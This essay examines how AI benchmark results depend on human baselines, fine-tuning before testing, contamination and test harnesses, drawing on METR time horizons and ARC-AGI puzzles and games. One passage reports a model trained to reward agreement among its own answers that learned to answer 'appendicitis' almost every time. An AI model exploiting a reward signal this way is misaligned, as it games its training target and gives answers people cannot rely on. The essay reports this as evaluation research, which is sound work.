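The geometric mean time is about 7 minutes for the maintainers and 88 minutes for the contractors. A model that succeeds half the time on problems like these therefore has a horizon of 88 minutes measured against the contractors, but 7 minutes measured against the maintainers. More generally, if one group takes 1/k of another group's time on every task, log t falls by log k throughout, and the curve fits equally well with h divided by k. Here k is about 12, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, using contractors rather than maintainers as the baseline makes AI look about 25 months more advanced.

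Four problems is a very small sample, and one of the contractors' solutions wasn't good enough to use without changes. The factor of 12 also doesn't apply to METR's published horizons, because METR's standard tasks need much less background. Still, it is clear that less prepared people take longer, which makes the model appear more capable.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On Problem 11, a maintainer took five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, yet no model fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. But contractors and models seemed to struggle for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while models knew them but had trouble with the wider codebase. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. That suits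 an employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer, but an employer thinking of replacing a maintainer needs to know how long the task would take the maintainer.

Using a different group of people leaves the doubling time unchanged if their times differ by the same factor on every task, but the factor may vary between tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with estimates of how long each would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. Time horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates explain part of the difference, because they were especially low on the easiest problems compared with the times of METR's contractors. Low estimates on easy problems would make weaker models look worse and progress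 look faster.

Motivation also matters. METR's payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move to one that paid better. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate crosses that of people. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches the human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

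### METR's measurements in 2026

METR's current method has more tasks, about 230 according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). People generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The models also get some preparation, since METR first tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability.

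Two reanalyses tested how far the results depend on the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but the horizons themselves changed more. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

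In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found almost no rise in difficulty for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be the time people spend reading instructions, which can lengthen a task without making it harder for a model.

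By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the factor of 12 between contractors and maintainers would equal 13 months of progress instead of 25.

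Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Nobody has timed a person on these tasks, so their lengths are estimates that depend on the background the person is assumed to have. Other new tasks call for judgment, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. They design evaluations for a living, so this is a demanding standard, and a freelancer new to the field might also have produced nothing useful.

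*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using model performance to predict how long tasks take humans, instead of running a new human study for each benchmark. This could save a lot of money, but the scale still has to be calibrated on measured human times. If the people who were timed were unfamiliar with the work, the predicted times will also be for people new to it.

### What a human baseline should report

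In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to compare people and AI reliably. They proposed a checklist for designing and reporting baselines.

A report should describe people's general skill separately from their familiarity with the particular work, because the two can affect completion times in opposite ways. Kwa and colleagues believe their contractors were more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but knew less about the code than an ordinary employee would, which lengthens them. The term "expert baseline" is ambiguous because it could describe either the contractors or the people who maintain the code.

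Lampinen recommends giving models demonstrations whenever people see examples or do practice trials. If the experimenters refined the human materials through pilot studies, it may be fair to tune the model's prompt too. Testers should try several prompts and make sure the demonstrations don't give away the answers. They can also withhold preparation from both sides, as ARC-AGI-3 does by giving neither people nor models the rules of its games. Lampinen also insists on testing real people instead of assuming that their grammar is perfect.

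Tools and time limits need the same care. On most of its longer tasks, METR excluded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, but people could use AI on seven machine-learning tasks, which may have raised the human scores. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on those seven tasks, whereas on most others they aimed for a target score as quickly as possible. A report should also include failed attempts and how people were paid. Otherwise readers can't tell whether people failed because the task was too hard or because giving up paid better.

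### The problem of lifetime experience

One might object that the comparison is still unfair, because no number of practice trials or demonstrations can equalize prior experience. Adults take a test after decades of seeing, talking and working, while a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Most comparisons need a stated reference group, such as "professionals with about five years' experience who have never seen this code", rather than equal histories. A claim that a model matches this group on certain tasks can be correct and useful regardless of how each side acquired its ability. Kwa and colleagues accept that a time horizon is always relative to the tasks and to the people's skill and background. The preparation that a study can control also makes a large difference. METR's maintainers and contractors all had a lifetime of human experience, but familiarity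 with one codebase seems to account for much of the twelvefold gap between the two groups.

The reply doesn't justify an unqualified claim that AI has reached "human level", because such a claim doesn't specify which group of people AI is being compared with. It also fails for claims about how efficiently a system learns, which is how some researchers define intelligence. A test of those claims has to measure past experience too. Lampinen's results show that a model can handle nested sentences as reliably as the people in the experiment, but not whether it could have learned to do so from the amount of language a person hears.

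## What changes when systems are fine-tuned for the test?

Researchers once trained a separate system for each benchmark. Each benchmark came with solved examples for training and new ones for the test, and competitors usually trained on the same examples. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that rankings from that period carried over well from one benchmark to another. A system that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, tended to do better on other image benchmarks too. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 made it normal to test a system without changing its parameters for each task. OpenAI tested it on dozens of tasks with only an instruction or a few demonstrations in the prompt.

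### Why a ban on fine-tuning is hard to enforce

A tester can refuse to fine-tune a model, but can't undo the training its developer has already done. If the general training data includes thousands of multiple-choice questions with answers, it prepares the model for multiple-choice exams even if it contains no questions from the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task", distinguishes it from contamination, and considers it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

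Their examples come from developers' own reports. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instructions with example answers in pretraining, the long first stage of general training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by testing which one did best on benchmarks.

Developers can also automate the choice of pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text. Even if every document kept is an ordinary web page with no test question in it, the selection still carries information about the test.

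Checks for contamination look for something narrower, namely reused test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This check is thorough, but it isn't meant to remove practice at the same kind of work, which is often why developers collect the data.

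*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) tested 12 older models on 16 classification datasets to look for the effects of such practice. The models were much more likely to do better than always giving the most common answer if a dataset was released before their training data was collected. The newer datasets weren't harder for systems fine-tuned on them, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap.

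Their search for examples of the test tasks in the fine-tuning data is less conclusive. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of one inference task, and Vicuna did 10.6% better on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But Alpaca, also built from LLaMA, gained 24.2% on a task for which they found no examples. Either the search missed some or general instruction training helped by itself.

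### Giving every model the same preparation

If testers can't stop some models from arriving prepared, they can prepare all of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call this "train-before-test". It works as follows:

1. Choose a benchmark with at least 1,000 training examples that are separate from the test questions.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same examples, going through them five times. Repeat this at three learning rates, which control how far each example shifts the parameters.
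3. Keep the version of each model that does best on a further set of questions held back for this purpose.
4. Give the chosen versions the test questions, without demonstrations, and rank them.

The study applied this to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The benchmarks covered language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both put A above B and A above C, but they put B and C in opposite orders, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

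Without fine-tuning, the average tau between two benchmarks' rankings of the 61 models was 0.52. After identical fine-tuning it was 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 disagree about which model is better in about 24% of model pairs, compared with about 12% at a tau of 0.76. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed poorly before fine-tuning, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterward.

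The scores also became nearly one-dimensional. If they were exactly so, each model would have a single strength s, and its score on any benchmark would be

score = a + b × s

where a and b depend only on the benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that the best single dimension accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. The models' positions on this dimension rose with the amount of computing used to train them.

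Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are better, since ranking models by size would also give the same order on every benchmark. To check whether fine-tuning had imposed an artificial order, the study measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models (those without instruction training), rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, which is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out a difference already present. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51.

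The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat better than it is. The study dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. It also left out models with more than 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for the much larger models that now lead the field. Outsiders can't test many of those models this way because their developers restrict fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks also come with no training data.

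Train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning how well it does after a certain kind of preparation. Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have taken the right course. That is a problem if the examiner wants to know who would learn best, but an employer who needs someone right away may care only about who has already taken the course.

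Train-before-test allows up to 50,000 solved examples per benchmark, and few human baselines involve nearly that much practice. If a fine-tuned model beats people who had a short tutorial, the result shows that developers can train a model to that level, but not that the released model was already there. Identical fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that each model reaches its best score, since one procedure may suit some models better than others.

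### Preparing a model without a training set

The choice of training data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

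Wang and Heckel propose a version of train-before-test that needs only one solved example. Reinforcement learning on this example mainly teaches the model the benchmark's required answer format. The model then trains on the test questions without the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one.

Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers can fail badly. When Wang and Heckel skipped the solved example on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and was right in 25% of cases. The method is also unsuitable for programming, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to whether the code works.

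Wang and Heckel trained models on test questions without giving them the answers. To check whether the models were just adapting to particular questions, they trained them on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had probably learned more than that. On two other mathematics benchmarks, the method made model rankings much more consistent. In a trial with one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning.

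The method also bears on whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel applied their preparation to all the models, the gap nearly vanished. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task.

That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model caught up after a small amount of the kind of training the others had already had. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that the ability was mostly there already, but it doesn't rule out that both kinds of training improved reasoning. Wang and Heckel also capped answers at 3,072 tokens (fragments of text), which may have held back models trained to reason at length. One exception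 was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions and kept its lead. Yue and colleagues likewise found that such training adds something new.

On the diagnosis test, preparation raised the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen models scored about as well as doctors. The models received all the information about each patient at once, and another model summarized the long sections. Wang and Heckel didn't test the more realistic version, in which the model has to choose which examinations to request. The doctors' score came from an earlier study, so they didn't have the same preparation as the models.

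### When prompting matched specialised training

Fine-tuning isn't always the best use of task data. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4, a general model, scored 90.2% with a prompting method called Medprompt.

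For each test question, Medprompt finds similar questions in the benchmark's training set and shows them to GPT-4 as examples, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. It then asks the test question several times with the answer options in different orders and takes the most common answer. Medprompt therefore relies on solved exam questions, as fine-tuning would, but puts them in the prompt. A rule that banned fine-tuning but allowed any prompt would still permit the use of these questions.

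GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 were built on different models, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model. The advantage of elaborate prompts didn't last. In 2024, Nori and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 96% on MedQA with a simple prompt, and that including examples in the prompt tended to worsen its performance.

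### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each shows a few pairs of grids linked by a hidden rule, and the test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), every puzzle follows a different rule so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. The 400 public training puzzles introduce the format and basic ideas such as objects and counting. Another 400 public puzzles and 200 unpublished ones are for evaluation. Half of the unpublished puzzles are called "semi-private" because ARC Prize has sent them to commercial models and they could have leaked.

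In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles with limited computing power and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had yet tested a version without that training. OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data.

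The rules allowed training on those puzzles, which are meant for that. Some contestants went further and trained their models on each test puzzle's examples during the test. But we can't tell from the preview's score how well the model would have done on its first encounter with ARC puzzles.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. These results don't show how much of the drop from the earlier version's scores came from removing the ARC training, because the released model differed in other ways too. It could also process images, had less computing power available during the test and had extra training for use as a product. OpenAI said it hadn't trained this model directly on ARC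 puzzles, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely.

The human figures vary just as much. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited 946 people online to try the public evaluation puzzles. Each person did a tutorial and then received five puzzles, with feedback after each attempt.

| Test-taker | Semi-private puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles | Private puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
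| o3 preview, limited computing | 75.7% | 82.8% | – |
| o3 preview, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | 91.5% | – |
| Released o3, low setting | 41% | – | – |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% | – | – |
| Average person online, two attempts | – | 60.2% | – |
| Two individual testers | – | – | 97% and 98% |

On the public puzzles, where a direct comparison is possible, the preview beat the average person by 23 points even with limited computing. Many people dropped out, but the preview would still have been clearly ahead if they had solved every remaining puzzle, since LeGris and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the human average to only 65.4%. The preview scored below the two individual testers, although they took a different set of puzzles. For 97.8% of the public puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each one found the answer within two attempts.

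*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the preview as the first system to pass the "nominal human baseline". That description is fair if the baseline is an average online worker, but not if it is a capable person who tries hard. The released model's 53% can't be confidently ranked against the online average, because the puzzles were different and the semi-private ones were somewhat harder for the preview.

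The preview was also more expensive than people. It was later estimated to cost $26 per semi-private puzzle with limited computing and $4,560 with more, whereas ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. An employer with a budget of $10 per puzzle could have afforded a person but not the preview.

It has since become harder to find a model that is new to these puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. They infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they can't tell whether Google included it on purpose or how much it raised the score. For ARC-AGI-3, they replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games.

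## How did the harness change the result on ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. By November, the best official score had risen from below 1% to 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but some came from changing what information the harness let a model keep between moves.

### The games and the score

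Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses a key, undoes a move or selects a cell, and then sees what changed. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to imitate existing games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

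ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 others and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says the unpublished games are harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Whichever is right, a score on the public games can't be treated as a score on the semi-private ones.

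The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, its score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the score for beating the baseline is capped a little above 100%.

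Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck earns 25% of 6/15, or 10%, despite completing 60% of the levels. If it had matched the human baseline on those three levels, it would still have earned only 40%. The final score is the average over all the games, so a model with a low score may still have completed a fair number of levels.

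To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* report considers the effect negligible because the model would score at most 4% on that level anyway. The loss on that level is indeed small, but the model also can't play the later levels, which count for more and which it might have played well once it understood the rules.

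### What the human baseline represents

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, with one attempt at each and no practice. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they completed. They had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

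ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person can complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people completed the game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

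At launch, the headline scores were 100% for people and less than 1% for AI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these numbers are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least one person completed, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published human games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the AI scale. A score of 100% on that scale represents much better play than an average first attempt, because people who couldn't finish a level don't count towards the AI scale's baseline.

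Until April 2026, ARC Prize used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player's number of actions on each level. It found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that others had no chance of meeting. Switching to the median and slightly raising the cap on level scores increased results by only about half a percentage point.

The human baseline may be too easy to beat, because people earned a bonus for completing games but nothing extra for using few actions. Some restarted levels to improve their efficiency anyway, but others may have explored more freely than they would have if every action had cost them money.

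### The rule against custom harnesses

For the official leaderboard, ARC Prize originally told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and should try to win. The model had no tools, and its written reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, but the program that passed messages between the game and the model was still a harness in the broad sense.

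The rule was meant to keep out help from people who knew the benchmark. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these games. A designer who has played the public games can write advice into the prompt or choose tools that suit them. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The people at the testing centre had no briefing, so the models shouldn't have one. Anyone with a custom harness can report its score on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default. The rule doesn't reveal whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games, which ARC Prize also objects to.

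Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

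The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats this as clear evidence that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to games they haven't. But TR87 isn't among the three games the report says the researchers worked with. So by the report's own account, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which is weaker evidence that gains don't carry over. Only two of 14 people finished BP35, but the ten best players all completed at least six of its nine levels, so the game wasn't beyond most people. The TR87 result does support the report's other conclusion, that the test's format wasn't what held Opus 4.6 back, because the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough to play almost as efficiently as people.

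Custom harnesses soon raised scores much further. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happened, and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Part of that gain came from reruns. If a game scored below 80, Schema ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. These results show what can be built around existing models, but they don't show how much of the credit belongs to the designers.

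### What GPT-5.6 Sol was forgetting

OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 raised a different problem, because it involved no advice about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set. OpenAI's staff studied its attempts and found two features of the official harness that made it hard for the model to learn.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it writes a visible reply, and the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. But if it worked out that stepping on a blue tile rotates a distant shape, then replied only with "up", it would have to work out the tile's effect again on its next turn.

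The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 pictures could fit. One late level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI ran the games through its newer programming interface with two settings turned on. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model spent less time thinking before each move and stuck to its strategies better. OpenAI reports only a combined result for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

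The change narrowed the gap between the model and the average human tester from about 35 points to 10. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an obvious interest in finding fault with the test. But ARC Prize soon found an even larger effect in its own experiments with OpenAI's next model.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without the adapter

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for preserving private reasoning and compacting long conversations. The table shows the score at each reasoning setting and the total cost, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

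| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by about three with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences that small may be due to chance. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

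The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. With reasoning effort set to none, the model presumably has little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the long history may account for much of that increase.

Under the standard harness, Astra had to write down anything it would need later. It developed a compact shorthand. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. These notes were good enough to solve many games, but the model still had to reconstruct whatever they left out. Across the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. They were also about 3.7 times as fast overall.

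At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Since the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, this is strong evidence that Astra with the adapter outplayed most of the first-time players in the study. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it eventually solved. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses.

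### Why 99.9% and 7.8% can't be compared

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." According to The Next Web, news coverage, including its own, widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness, so the 92-point gap reflects both a better model and a better memory.

With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold increase that would have been a major advance on its own. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points. How much of the total gain to credit to the model and how much to the harness depends on which change comes first. Changing the model first credits it with 55 points and the harness with 37. To compare the two models with the adapter, we would need Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games. The nearest available figure is OpenAI's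 38.3%, which comes from the public games.

The same problem affects a comparison that favoured Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in the official test. The two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games, and Sol had already done better on the public games than on the semi-private ones before the settings changed.

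Even the standard condition has changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. When ARC Prize tested the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, it reworded the prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says the organization didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have scored higher with the new prompt.

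### Results up to December 2026

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives recent scores for the leading models with both the standard harness and the adapter. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was presumably the adapter, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
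|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points with the adapter. That lead is weak evidence about which model is better, because it is small and both scores are close to the maximum. The standard harness is now more useful for ranking these models, because their scores span 31 points with it but are all within three points of each other with the adapter.

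The harness also changes how the models compare with people. With adapters, all four models score at or near 100%, the score of someone who completes every game at the baseline's pace. None gets that close with the standard harness, but all four still score above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. That estimate was for the public games, however, and Gemini 4 Argon only just exceeds it.

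### Is memory help or part of the system?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every provider the same simple interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve each game and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The harness does test a useful skill, because a model that can leave itself good notes is better equipped for long jobs in which its working memory has to be cleared. Fable 5.2's lead may reflect a real advantage in this skill.

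OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use a model. Its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and they keep that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Deleting it after every move handicaps the models in a way that normal use of those products doesn't. The settings weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3, and any developer who pays for access to the model can switch them on.

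François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted this last point. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if all customers could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue," but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. There was also a dispute about whether the original test was neutral. ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude, in which case the common harness didn't give every model the same memory.

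When comparing AI with people, it makes more sense to treat this kind of memory as part of the system. The human testers remembered what they had worked out from one move to the next, without having to choose a few notes and forget the rest. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI, and the adapter comes closer to that in how it handles memory. The adapter also seems to reveal competence more than create it, judging by how much task information it adds, because what it preserves comes from the model's own play.

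The match isn't exact, because a model can keep its earlier reasoning word for word until compaction shortens it, whereas people without a scratch pad forget details. Code tools would widen the difference. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code, the model wrote its own programs for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols. People had nothing comparable, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

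It is also hard to check what a provider's memory features do. ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's interface preserves. The *ARC-AGI-3* report predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside providers' products, as step-by-step reasoning did when OpenAI built it into o1. That would make it harder to tell a general memory feature from one that a provider has tuned for puzzle games. Testing on unpublished games helps, but a feature tuned for this style of game could still work on them.

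### Publishing both scores

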